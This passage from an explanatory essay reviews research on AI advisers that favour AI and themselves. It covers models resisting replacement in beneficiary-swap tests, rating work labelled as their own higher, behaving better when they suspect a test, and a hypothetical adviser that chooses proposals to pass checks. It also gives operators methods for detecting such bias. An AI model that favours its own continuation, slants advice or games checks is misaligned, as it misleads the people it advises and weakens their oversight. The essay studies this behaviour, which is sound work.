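Whether this is unfair depends on the job. An employer might reasonably prefer a clerk who is comfortable with new tools. But checking an AI system's work is also a skill, one the company in the invoice case would badly need if it adopted the adviser's plan. A model that screened applicants for the accounts department could make it harder to hire the people most likely to catch the adviser's mistakes.

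Telling the model to be fair did not solve the problem. When Mao and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to disregard enthusiasm or scepticism about AI, it began to prefer applicants who didn't mention AI to those who trusted it. Its preference for the first group over applicants who stressed human checks also rose, from 13 to 82. A form that made the model score skills, achievements and professionalism separately from attitude to AI worked better. It cut GPT-4o's preference for trusting applicants over those who didn't mention AI from 81 to 14, but the penalty for stressing human checks mostly remained, and in one comparison it grew.

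These large scores come from comparing two versions of the same résumé. When the models compared two different applicants for the same kind of job, real differences in qualifications mostly decided the result. GPT-4o's preference for the trusting applicant over the one who stressed human checks fell from 81 to about 6. If ties split evenly, about 53% of the people hired would be the trusting kind, instead of 50%. Six of the seven models scored 7 or less, and the old Claude 3 Haiku scored 19.

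### Simulated boards

Mao and colleagues worried about what happens when a company has hired this way for years and its leaders all trust AI. They simulated boards of directors, each with five copies of GPT-4o that shared the same attitude, and had them vote on business proposals. Some proposals were sound, and others had a fatal flaw, such as savings larger than the department's budget or an AI agent with no spending limit.

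| Attitude of the board | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Uses AI without taking sides | 100% | 77.0% |
| Never mentions AI | 97.5% | 51.4% |
| Sceptical of AI | 97.5% | 14.9% |

The trusting boards approved every flawed proposal to hand decisions to AI agents, but only 72% of those about ordinary business. The sceptical boards caught most of the flaws in both kinds of proposal and still approved as many sound proposals as the trusting boards did.

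However, the boards' attitudes came from written instructions. The instructions for a trusting director described human judgement as often inconsistent, slow or biased, and those for a sceptical director called for manual checks. Before voting, every board also read an analysis of the proposal labelled as the work of an AI agent. The models told to trust AI went along with this analysis, and those told to check things did so. This shows that GPT-4o follows its instructions, which is useful to anyone who gives an AI reviewer a personality. It is very weak evidence about real directors who like AI, because they could still notice that the savings exceed the budget.

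The neutral boards are more worrying because they approved 77% of the flawed proposals, including 95% of those that would hand decisions to AI agents, even though their instructions asked for reliable information and routine review, with no strong feelings about AI. But GPT-4o, which filled every role in the simulation from writing the proposals to advising the board, is an old model, and a newer one might catch far more of the flaws. The approval rates also imply that there were only 37 different flawed proposals, each shown once as the work of a person and once as the work of an AI.

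It is also doubtful that biased hiring would lead to a board full of AI enthusiasts. A preference that turns 50% into 53% would take a long time to change a board's makeup, and people who trust AI may change their minds after a bad experience with it. There is better evidence that biased advice affects individual hiring decisions. Guey and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw recommendations from a racially biased AI system chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI advice chose equally from each group.

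### Why an excess does not identify its cause

The degree counts and the older models' bets are hard to reconcile with models being right about AI. The product rankings are too, if benchmark scores are a fair standard. But advice that favors AI too much can come from an honest error or from a bonus, and it looks the same in both cases.

In the branch trial, the adviser valued the takeover at £10,800 when it was worth £9,000. In the scoring formula, in thousands of pounds, a fair benchmark fixes V at 9, so e + b·S must equal 1.8. This excess could be all honest error (e), all bonus (b·S) or any mixture of the two, and more trials of the same kind would only measure their sum more precisely.

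What the adviser stood to gain is a clue to the cause. No answer in the degree counts or the bets would have given the answering model a larger role, so S was zero unless "itself" means AI in general. Honest error is the simpler explanation for those results. The makers did stand to gain from the product rankings, which makes a bonus more plausible, but a model's training data may also have included more about its maker's products than about rival products.

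A bonus can also change the recommendation without changing the estimates. Suppose the adviser correctly predicts monthly savings of £10,000 from the form and £9,000 from the takeover, but still recommends the takeover. Its signed errors are zero, so a test of its estimates alone would not reveal a problem. The manager could find the discrepancy by comparing the recommendation with the estimates, then ask what other benefit of the takeover is worth £1,000 a month.

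As with the invoice plans, an excess changes the advice only when the options are close. Taken at face value, the average salary errors would lead a model to rank an AI job above a better-paid one only if the other job paid at most about 7% more. But people probably want advice most when the choice is close.

Finding out whether an excess contains a bonus takes a beneficiary swap.

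## Does the advice change when the adviser stands to gain or lose?

A beneficiary swap tests whether an adviser's recommendation changes with who stands to gain. An adviser that recommends having an AI take over the invoices should recommend it just as strongly when an equally good rival would get the job, because neither the plan's true value nor an honest mistake about that value depends on who benefits.

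A fair swap is hard to arrange with real products because the adviser has to believe that the rival is equally good. If its training text described the rival as unreliable, it could prefer itself for that reason and not because it stands to gain. The adviser also needs to know which of the two systems it is. Some researchers avoid these problems by inventing AI systems that the adviser knows only by their test scores. Others keep the real products and change which one the adviser believes it is.

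### The same upgrade from both sides

Migliarini and colleagues invented 1,000 upgrade decisions and put each one to a model twice, in separate conversations. In one, they told the model that it was a company's current system and showed it its own scores on three to five standard tests, along with those of a possible replacement. In the other, they told it that it was the replacement and showed it the same numbers. Both times they asked whether the company should switch. The replacement scored higher on average, by up to five percentage points and typically by about two.

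This gives four possible pairs of answers:

| | As the new system, the model says keep the old one | As the new system, the model says switch |
|---|---|---|
| **As the old system, it says keep the old one** | Consistent | Favours itself both times |
| **As the old system, it says switch** | Opposes itself both times | Consistent |

The self-preservation rate is the share of decisions in which the model favours itself in both roles. A model that thinks a two-point improvement isn't worth the trouble can say so in both roles and score zero, so the rate can be measured without deciding how large an improvement justifies an upgrade.

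In one example, the new system beat the old one on all three tests, by about 1, 5 and 9 points. In the role of the old system, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b recommended that the company keep it because the replacement might fit less well with the company's safety, audit and regulatory procedures, though nobody had mentioned any. In the role of the new system, it recommended the switch as a "strategic advantage". Worrying about integration is reasonable, but the biased models tended to raise integration problems when they were the old system and dismiss them when they were the new one.

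Across 23 models, the self-preservation rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for Grok 4 Fast without reasoning. Thirteen models scored above 40%. More capable models did not reliably score lower. GPT-5.2 scored 61.3%, up from 20.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1, while Mistral Nemo, a much weaker model than either, scored 76.9%. The 23 models do not include the current flagships from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which may behave differently.

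### Telling bias from inconsistency

A model that flipped a coin each time would favour itself in both roles in 25% of decisions. More generally, if a model recommends keeping the old system with probability r whatever its role, and answers independently each time, it favours itself both times with probability

r × (1 − r)

which is never more than 25%. It also opposes itself both times with exactly the same probability. The way to remove this noise is to subtract the rate at which a model opposes itself from the rate at which it favours itself. The result is also the difference the role makes to how often the model recommends keeping the old system.

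Migliarini and colleagues give all four outcomes for six models:

| Model | Keeps the old system both times | Switches both times | Favours itself both times | Opposes itself both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.2% | 22.8% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.8% | 22.5% | 76.6% | 0.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.2% | 19.1% | 75.9% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.9% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 0.9% |
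| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 2.5% | 63.3% | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3% | 66.3% | 3.7% | 23.7% |

Noise can't explain the results for the first five models, because they almost never opposed themselves. Grok 4 Fast recommended keeping the old system in 77.2% of decisions when it was that system and in 0.2% when it was the replacement.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. It chose to keep the old system 10% of the time when it played the old system and 30% of the time when it played the new one. So its very low self-preservation rate doesn't mean that it ignored its role. The researchers' regression is less clear. Claude's role had no significant effect on its own (p = 0.075), but the effect varied with the size of the improvement.

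For the other 17 models, the paper gives only the self-preservation rate. GPT-5.2's 61.3% is far higher than role-blind noise could produce. GPT-5.1's 20.3% could reflect a moderate bias or none.

### Close calls, reasoning and instructions

Models favoured themselves most when the new system was less than two points better, and less as the gap widened. Migliarini and colleagues interpret this as opportunism, with models exploiting cases where nobody could prove them wrong. A simpler explanation is that a fixed bonus in the scoring formula changes the decision only when the options are close. A model with such a bonus would produce this pattern even if it never considered whether anyone would notice.

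The researchers also asked models to judge the same upgrades as outside evaluators with no stake in either system. For small improvements, they often preferred to keep the old system, presumably because switching has costs. Models in the old system's role still preferred to keep it when the improvements were much larger. The published figures for gpt-oss-20b imply that it recommended upgrading in 42% of decisions as the old system, about 80% as a neutral judge and 96% as the new system. Most of its bias was therefore against being replaced, but it also recommended itself too often as the new system.

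A serious reason to switch did not reliably reduce self-preservation. In a variant with six models, the old and new systems were equally capable, but the old one more often wrote code with security flaws. Self-preservation rates ranged from 31% to 78%. Compared with the main test, three models favoured themselves less and three more.

Reasoning before answering usually reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot, and the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 85.6% without reasoning to 41.6% with it. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 49.4%, higher than the 39.9% DeepSeek-V3.2 scored without reasoning.

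Reasoning could help a model notice its own conflict of interest. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) gave Claude models subjective choices in which one option was tied to the model itself. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less when it reasoned more, because it increasingly noticed the conflict and declined to judge its own option, rather than because it chose more evenly among the options. A manager might welcome that candour but would still need somebody else to assess the takeover.

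Migliarini and colleagues also added various sentences to the instructions, with these effects on the self-preservation rate:

| Added instruction | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% | 54.8% |
| Be honest, helpful and harmless | 77.4% | 35.3% | 48.9% |
| A competing model is answering the same question | 81.4% | 38.9% | 60.2% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% | 36.5% |
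| The losing system will be shut down | 78.0% | 23.9% | 50.9% |
| Put the company's benefit above your own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% | 38.2% |
| Accept replacement if a better model appears | 32.1% | 3.2% | 12.2% |

The results for Qwen3-30B Thinking varied by about 15 points between runs even without added instructions, so only the largest changes in that column are meaningful.

If the models were planning to survive, the warning about shutdown should have made them resist more. It made almost no difference to Qwen3-30B Instruct, and the other two models resisted slightly less with the warning. This is only weak evidence against a plan, because many of the ordinary prompts already mentioned shutting a system down.

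An order to accept replacement reduced self-favouring far more than a general request for honesty did. Qwen3-30B Instruct still favoured itself in about a third of decisions under that order, whereas clear instructions had ended Gemini's resistance to shutdown. Describing the new model as a fine-tuned version of the old one also reduced self-favouring. Migliarini and colleagues think that models resist replacement less when the successor counts as a continuation of themselves. But a company would also expect fewer problems when moving to a modified version of a system it already uses, so part of the change could be sensible advice.

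### Real products

The invented systems had no makers or reputations. In a further test, Migliarini and colleagues told models their real identities and showed them published test results for real competitors. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger test results of the two sides. GPT-5.1 also preferred GPT-5.2 to challengers from other companies.

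The experiment can't separate bias toward the maker's products from sound advice. The result resembles Dubash and Friedler's finding that models rank their makers' products slightly too high. But GPT-5.1 justified its choices by citing things like compatibility with a company's other software, which is a good reason to stay with one supplier.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any challenger, in 51% to 100% of trials. The challengers it accepted included GPT-5, which had scored 68.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with Claude's 83.4%. An operator who followed this advice might have replaced a better system with a worse one.

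### Changing only the name

Lehr and colleagues changed the beneficiary without changing the products. Some models can't identify themselves when a programmer connects to them directly, because the instructions that name them are used only on the public website. Without a name, GPT-4o showed no clear preference when matching "GPT" and "Gemini" with good and bad words. When told that it was ChatGPT, it gave GPT the favourable match 94% of the time. When told that it was Gemini, it did so only 0.2% of the time.

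The preference appeared even when the model's identity was invented. Lehr and colleagues told the models that they were Kingo, a fictional model from a fictional company, and the models then favoured both Kingo and the company. Knowledge of Kingo's quality can't explain this, because Kingo didn't exist.

Matching words is a long way from giving business advice, so the researchers also had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash advise on three decisions. An executive was considering a marketing manager who had praised one AI model and dismissed another. A software firm was considering a security product, and a hospital was considering a medical chatbot, each built on one of the competing models. GPT-4o rated the chatbot's safety as follows, on a scale from 1 to 7:

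| | Chatbot runs on GPT | Chatbot runs on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o believes it is ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| GPT-4o believes it is Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

These four numbers are enough to separate a bonus for "itself" from other differences in the ratings. Under its own name, GPT-4o rated the GPT chatbot 0.15 points safer than the Gemini chatbot. Under Gemini's name, it rated the GPT chatbot 0.55 points less safe. If the bonus is the same size under either name, GPT-4o rated the Gemini chatbot about 0.2 points safer before the bonus, then added about 0.35 points for whichever chatbot ran on the model whose name it was using. The 0.2-point difference may be correct or an ordinary error, but the 0.35-point bonus depends only on the name.

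Across all three decisions, which covered the job candidates and the two products, the models rated the option linked to their supposed identity higher 65.6% of the time. When Lehr and colleagues repeated half of the experiments and told the models to be neutral and unbiased, the figure was almost the same, at 64.9%.

The percentages make the rating differences look larger than they were. Most were under a quarter of a point, but they produced a clear majority because the models gave nearly the same ratings every time. Gemini also sometimes favored the competitor. It rated a medical chatbot built on Claude as slightly safer than one built on Gemini, even when operating under its true name.

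### Judging work without a name on it

Models mostly stop preferring their own work when nobody tells them whose work they are judging. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that the shared preference for AI-written text described earlier was weaker for research papers and films than for products. Models chose papers with GPT-4's abstracts 78% of the time, compared with 61% for people, and films with its plot summaries 70% of the time, compared with 58% for people. Only 13 research assistants supplied the human choices, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

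Żatuchin estimated that models' extra preference for their own text was 1.9 percentage points overall. It also varied, from −1.0 points for papers to 1.3 for products and 5.4 for films. To test whether chance could explain the overall figure, he recalculated it for all 120 possible ways of assigning the models as authors. Seventeen gave an extra preference at least as large (p = 0.14). Żatuchin discloses a commercial interest: he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. His calculation, however, uses the original researchers' public data.

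*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reached a different conclusion about hiring, where applicants use AI to write their résumés and employers use it to screen them. According to the University of Maryland (2026), the study found that models may systematically prefer résumés they wrote themselves. A model could recognise its own style more easily in a long résumé than in a short product description, or it could simply write in whatever style it considers good.

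Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style as a factor by having ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200. The models then scored their own and one another's selections without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than the others', but often because the selections were good. For example, Kimi K2.6 rated its own more than a point higher than the others' on a seven-point scale, and nearly every other model also ranked Kimi's among the best.

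The models' preference for their own work disappeared after the researchers controlled for quality and for how generous each judge was. This analysis excluded two of the ten models, which had given almost everything similar scores. A different analysis of all ten also found no significant preference.

The researchers then labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label. Scores under the two labels differed by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, and the difference was about the same whether the labels were true or false. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's.

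In a smaller test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of ten but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

This largely reconciles the two groups of findings. Models show little sign of favouring their own work when they have to recognise it themselves, but they do favour work they are told is theirs. The experiments with labels are more relevant to advice about the adviser's own role. An adviser that proposes to take over the invoices doesn't need to recognise its own prose, because its role is written in the plan.

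### Playing a part

A model that argues for keeping "itself" may simply be following its instructions as it interprets them. Some prompts in the upgrade test told it to speak as the system described or to talk about its scores in the first person, and a model could play that role without any preference for being kept. When Migliarini and colleagues told Qwen3-30B Instruct that they were assessing its self-preservation instincts, its rate rose from 76.6% to 83.0%, as one might expect if the model was producing the behavior the prompt seemed to call for.

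Lehr and colleagues argue that role-playing doesn't explain their results, because models stayed biased when told to be neutral. This is only moderately convincing, since a model can play a Gemini that considers itself neutral. Better evidence comes from a version of the word test that replaced product names with "me" and "them". Models with no assigned identity still matched "me" with good words.

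The labels in the story experiment are harder to explain as acting, because the researchers asked for a score and gave the model no character to defend. Gupta and colleagues also saw self-promotion they hadn't requested. They couldn't distinguish a 2025 Claude model instructed to promote itself from the same model without that instruction, because the ordinary version already promoted itself about as often.

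Role-playing probably accounts for part of the very high rates in the upgrade test, but not for the whole preference. It may also matter less to an operator than to a researcher. A company that tells its adviser "you are our accounts system" has given it a role, and the resulting advice costs the company the same whether or not the adviser is role-playing. If role-playing is the cause, though, the company can address it by rewriting that instruction.

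### Noticing the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make these experiments understate the bias. A model that suspects its loyalties are being tested may give the answer it thinks will look good. Some models in the upgrade test described doing this in their reasoning. One considered whether the question was a trick and chose further evaluation as "the safe answer".

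Migliarini and colleagues searched the models' reasoning and answers for phrases about being tested. Most models used them in under 1% of cases. They then changed the internal activity of a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model to make it less aware of tests, and its self-preservation rate fell only from 56.7% to 56.2%. They take this as a sign that test awareness was not distorting their results.

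But that model had mentioned being tested in only 0.8% of cases, so there was little awareness to remove. When the researchers made it more aware of being tested, its self-preservation rate fell to 39.9%, which suggests that noticing a test can make a model look less biased. The method would have been more informative for Claude Haiku 4.5, which mentioned tests in 9.4% of cases and its own possible bias or conflict of interest in 42.6%, but the researchers couldn't apply it to that model. Haiku's self-preservation rate of about 13% may reflect an honest effort to be fair, or the model may have behaved better because it suspected a test.

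Keyword searches also miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. A list of benchmark scores followed by a question about shutdown doesn't look much like a company's real decision about its invoices, so a model that behaves well in the test might not behave well when advising the company.

### Deference is also a bias

An adviser that always yields to a challenger would have a self-preservation rate of zero. Some very small models also scored low because they didn't interpret "your system" as referring to themselves, and Migliarini and colleagues excluded them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly interpreted the question correctly, but its willingness to be replaced by weaker models suggests that deference partly explains its 3.5% rate.

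Deference is a negative bonus in the scoring formula. Suppose the takeover of the invoices is truly worth £10,500 a month, the new form is worth £10,000, and the adviser makes no honest error. If the adviser subtracts £800 from any plan that enlarges its own role, the takeover scores £9,700 and the adviser recommends the form. The adviser looks modest, but the company loses £500 a month. Developers who train models only to lower their self-preservation rates may produce this kind of deference.

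The experiments also cover a narrow range of stakes. The upgrade test threatens the model with replacement, and the business decisions in Lehr and colleagues' study offer wider use of a product that shares the model's name. Neither offers the advising model more data, a bigger budget or approval rights. A model that resists replacement might not change its advice to gain a bigger budget.

### Where a bonus comes from

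Swapping who would get the work can show that an adviser favors itself, but not why. The adviser might plan to keep its job, have been rewarded in training for offering further help, associate "me" with "good", or be following an instruction to promote itself. In each case, it would recommend the takeover more often when it would get the work.

The results with false names are evidence against a habit tied to one product name, at least in GPT-4o. If OpenAI's training had taught GPT-4o to promote ChatGPT as a brand, it should have kept doing so after the researchers told it that it was Gemini, but it favored Gemini instead. The results don't rule out a trained habit of recommending "my" services, because such a habit would follow the new name. They also don't rule out a plan by the model to promote itself, if it believed it was Gemini.

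A swap can also miss a bonus completely. Suppose training has taught the accounts adviser to favour any plan that gives work to an AI system, because its developer rewarded enthusiasm for AI in general. It adds £800 a month to every such plan, on top of an honest error of £400:

| Plan | True value | Honest error | Trained bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign the form | £10,000 | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |
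| The adviser takes over invoices | £9,000 | £400 | £800 | £10,200 |
| A rival AI takes over invoices | £9,000 | £400 | £800 | £10,200 |

The adviser recommends a takeover whichever AI system gets the job. The swap finds nothing wrong, and the company loses £1,000 a month.

The manager could expose the problem by comparing the AI plan with a matched plan that doesn't use AI. If an outside bookkeeping firm offered to do the same work for the same benefit, the adviser would value the firm's offer at £9,000 a month and the AI plan at £10,200. The manager would learn that the adviser overrates AI by £1,200 a month, but not that £800 of this came from the reward. Finding that out would require training copies of the adviser with and without the reward, which usually only the developer can do.

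## How an operator can weigh a recommendation

The manager with the faulty invoices can't retrain the adviser, but can question it further, ask another adviser, and try the plan on a small scale. The table shows the results to expect from five such checks if a single cause explained why the adviser recommended that it take over the invoices.

| Check | The advice is right | Honest error | Trained reward | Self-interest |
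|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary swap: an equally good rival would get the work | Still recommends the takeover | Still recommends the takeover | Recommends the new form, unless training rewarded AI use in general | Recommends the new form, unless the rival would serve its goal as well |
| Best plan with AI use capped | Offers a good plan that really is worth less | Offers a good plan but undervalues it | Offers a plan but keeps asking for more access | May offer a deliberately weak plan |
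| Second adviser from another maker | Usually agrees | Agrees if it makes the same mistake | Agrees if its maker rewards similar advice | Has no particular reason to agree |
| Pilot with a randomly chosen comparison group | The takeover usually beats the form | The form usually wins | The form usually wins | The form often wins, but the adviser may have picked a plan that would pass |
| Log of how often it recommends less of itself | Recommends less when less is better | Makes mistakes that may go either way | Rarely recommends less | Recommends less when that costs it little or someone is checking |

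No single check separates all four causes. Trained reward and self-interest are especially hard to tell apart, because they differ mainly in whether the adviser adapts to being checked.

An operator can do all five checks if it can question the adviser, keep records and run a trial. Only the developer can train copies of the adviser with and without an engagement reward, or look inside a model it keeps private. A company that bought its adviser from a software firm may also be unable to see the system prompt, but it can ask the firm whether the prompt tells the adviser to promote anything.

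### Asking for less AI

The capped plan is probably the easiest check. The manager asks for the best plan in which the adviser reads at most 200 of the 2,000 monthly invoices and approves no payments. This limit may lead the adviser to mention the new form even if it left the form out before.

It also shows how much more the rest of the proposal would save. If the adviser estimates savings of £9,800 a month with the capped plan and £10,800 with the takeover, the manager would be giving it approval rights and 1,800 more invoices to save an extra £1,000 a month. The manager can decide whether that is worthwhile without knowing why the adviser proposed the takeover.

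A weak capped plan is harder to interpret, because there may be no good way to cut errors without AI. The manager could ask an experienced clerk to improve the plan. If the clerk makes it much better in an afternoon, the adviser either missed something easy or left it out.

A log takes longer to become useful. Somebody has to record each piece of advice that affects the adviser's own role, and later record which choice was better. The manager can learn more from the direction of the adviser's mistakes than from the share of its advice that favours more AI, since more AI may often be right. Suppose the company eventually learns the right answer in 40 cases, and more AI was better in 25 of them. The adviser recommended more AI in 24 of those 25 cases, but also in 12 of the 15 where less was better. It made 13 mistakes, and 12 of them would have enlarged its role.

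That is strong evidence of a slant, though an adviser that honestly overestimates how well it reads foreign invoices could produce the same record. Few companies will settle 40 such cases in a year, so the manager could add old decisions whose results are known, after changing the names and dates.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Models often give different answers to the same question, so a single changed answer proves little. An adviser might recommend the takeover in six of ten conversations when it would get the work and in four of ten when a rival would. Even if the true rate were 50% in both cases, a gap at least that large would appear in about half of such comparisons.

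The number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two true rates. The 7.84 reflects the usual 80% chance of detection and 5% chance of a false alarm. For rates of 60% and 40%, n is 94, so the manager should plan on about 100 runs per condition. A smaller gap, 55% against 45%, would take about 390.

Each run should be a new conversation, so that the adviser can't see its earlier answers. The manager should also vary the wording and the details of the case, because a hundred runs of one question only test how the adviser responds to that question. A short program can do all of this, so the number of runs is rarely the main obstacle.

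### A pilot against the best alternative

The company could test the plan, rather than the adviser, by running a pilot in which the adviser handles the invoices for three months, and seeing whether wrong payments fall. But they might fall for other reasons, perhaps because the clerks take more care during a trial or because the supplier with the messiest invoices has gone out of business.

The company can address this with a comparison group, by assigning half its suppliers at random to the takeover and the other half to the new form, then comparing costs and wrong payments. It should assign whole suppliers rather than single invoices, since a supplier can hardly use the new form for some invoices and not others.

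The comparison group needs to use the new form because the form is the real alternative to the takeover. In the earlier branch trial, either plan would have looked successful compared with the old process, even though the form saved more.

A pilot needs more cases than a test using conversations, because wrong payments are fairly rare. Suppose the company pays 5% of invoices wrongly with the new form and would pay 3% wrongly with the takeover. The same formula gives about 1,500 invoices per group, or six weeks of the company's invoices. In practice the pilot would take longer, because one supplier with a confusing layout can cause dozens of errors, so 1,500 invoices from 30 suppliers provide less information than 1,500 from 500 suppliers.

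### Adding up the evidence

The manager can use Bayes' rule to combine the results of several checks. After each check, they multiply the current probability of each possible cause by the chance of seeing that result if the cause were true, then rescale the products to add up to 100%.

Every input in this example is invented. The manager starts out fairly trusting, then finds that the adviser no longer makes the recommendation in the beneficiary swap. The company runs the pilot anyway, and the takeover performs better than the form.

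| | The advice is right | Honest error | Trained reward | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the recommendation vanishes under the swap | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability after it vanishes | 20% | 8% | 40% | 32% |
| Chance that the pilot succeeds | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Probability after it succeeds | 38% | 4% | 28% | 30% |

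After the swap, for instance, the four products are 5, 2, 10 and 8, which add up to 25, so the advice has a 5/25, or 20%, chance of being right.

The example assumes that the checks are independent once the cause is known, so the result of the swap doesn't then help predict the result of the pilot. It also assumes a single cause. An adviser with a bonus can still recommend a good plan, so "the advice is right" means both that the takeover is the better plan and that no bonus contributed to the recommendation.

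This is why a successful pilot supports the plan but does not show that the adviser is unbiased. The inputs in the table are for a pilot that identifies the better plan 80% of the time, and an adviser whose recommendation is right one time in six if a trained reward caused it and one time in three if self-interest did. On those assumptions, success raises the chance that the takeover is better than the form from 37% to 70%, but lowers the chance that the adviser has a bonus only from 72% to 58%.

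More pilots would not help much with the second question. Even if the company repeated the pilot until nobody doubted that the takeover was better, the chance of a bonus would still be just under half, compared with the 30% the manager estimated before running any checks. The manager should then adopt the plan but be more suspicious of the adviser's next proposal than of this one.

The answer also depends heavily on how fair the swap was. An honest adviser might drop its recommendation because connecting a rival to the accounts costs money. If the chance of this were 20% rather than 10%, the chance of a bonus after the swap would be 56% instead of 72%.

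### Second opinions and hidden names

Advisers from different makers can share a bias, so their agreement may be weak evidence. All eleven models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested overestimated pay for AI jobs more than pay for other jobs.

Suppose an adviser recommends the takeover 90% of the time when the takeover is better and 40% of the time when it is worse, and the manager initially sees a 50% chance that it is better. One recommendation raises that chance to 69%. If a second adviser has the same record and makes its mistakes independently, its agreement raises the chance to 84%. But if the second adviser repeats 80% of the first adviser's mistakes, its agreement raises the chance only to 72%.

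Models share preferences about websites too. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers, and choose from the results. The study compared items from different websites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others. The twelve most common sites included only two that one model favoured and another avoided.

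These preferences could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a site the model avoided, the typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, it chose the worse item 2% of the time.

Hiding the source only partly helps. When the researchers removed web addresses and site names from the search results, the advantage of favoured sites shrank by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the disadvantage of avoided sites shrank by 5.9. Before that, the median advantage among the most common sites was 15 points and the median disadvantage was 18. In most models, showing the web address alone restored over 80% of the effect. Deleting an AI maker's name from a plan therefore does little if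 the name still appears in a link.

Song and colleagues also kept the items the same and swapped the site names attached to them. In shopping, models chose a product 19 to 65 points more often when it carried a favoured site's name. The effects were smallest for hotels, and some of those were too small to distinguish from chance.

The models seem to use the source to fill in missing facts. When a product's price was missing, some justified choosing a favoured shop by saying it is usually cheap. Adding the same price to both products made five models choose the favoured shop 3 to 28 points less often. Telling them that the shop had no bearing on the price had little effect. The manager would probably do better to measure how often each system misreads foreign invoices and include the figures in the question than to tell the adviser to ignore brands.

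Such a preference can arise without anyone rewarding it. Song and colleagues trained small models to pick the better of two products, and a made-up shop supplied the better one in 80% of the examples. When the products were equally good, the models later chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time. An adviser might make a similar honest error, favouring AI plans because they were usually better in its training examples.

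Hiding names also leaves the writing style visible. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between anonymous solutions to programming problems. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini, judging the same pairs, also chose Claude's 63% of the time. The difference of about 12 points between the two judges seems to come from features such as how well the code is documented. Claude showed no preference for its own solutions over Gemini's, whose code is also well documented.

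A neutral judge can also have biases. Claude Haiku favoured documented code so strongly that, when it served as the neutral judge, DeepSeek appeared biased towards its own work and Gemini against its own. Before asking for a second opinion, the manager should put every plan in the same format and at about the same length. Even then, a plan that mentions "the system already connected to our accounts" reveals who would benefit.

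### When the adviser can affect the check

In the takeover, the adviser would read the invoices, approve the payments and record the errors. If the company judges the pilot by those records, any mistake the adviser misses when approving a payment will probably be missing from the count too. This can happen without bad intent, just as people overlook their own errors when they proofread their writing.

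The company can have a clerk recheck a random sample of payments from both groups without being told which group each came from. Suppose the adviser reports that 1% of its payments were wrong, but the clerk finds errors in 12 of a sample of 300 of them, or 4%. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so the company should judge the takeover by the clerk's figure.

A pilot can make the plan hard to reverse if clerks leave or get out of practice while it runs. The company may then keep the takeover even if it saves less than the form would have. Rotating the clerks through the comparison group keeps them all in practice. The manager should also decide beforehand what result would end the pilot, because people can easily find reasons to continue once they are used to the new system.

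An adviser that plans ahead is the hardest problem. It might recommend a larger role only where the recommendation would survive a check, so its log would look excellent and its pilots would succeed. In the Bayesian example, a self-interested adviser had a 0.4 chance of passing the pilot, and an honest one had a 0.8 chance. If the self-interested adviser chose its proposals carefully enough to pass as often as the honest one, a successful pilot would raise the probability of self-interest from 32% to 46%.

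Such an adviser does no harm when its advice is good. It becomes dangerous when the company asks a question whose answer nobody can check in advance, such as whether to stop rechecking payments, and by then its record of good advice would be a strong argument for trusting it.

### Reading the adviser's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a manager who can read it might find the motive there. The manager learns something important if the adviser writes that approval rights would make it harder to replace, but much less if it writes only about saving money.

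Suppose a self-interested adviser mentions its own position in 30% of its recommendations, and any other adviser does so in 2%. If the probability of self-interest starts at 32%, one such remark would raise it to 88%, while a recommendation without one would lower it only to 25%. These figures are invented too, but the same imbalance occurs whenever advisers with a bad motive usually don't mention that motive.

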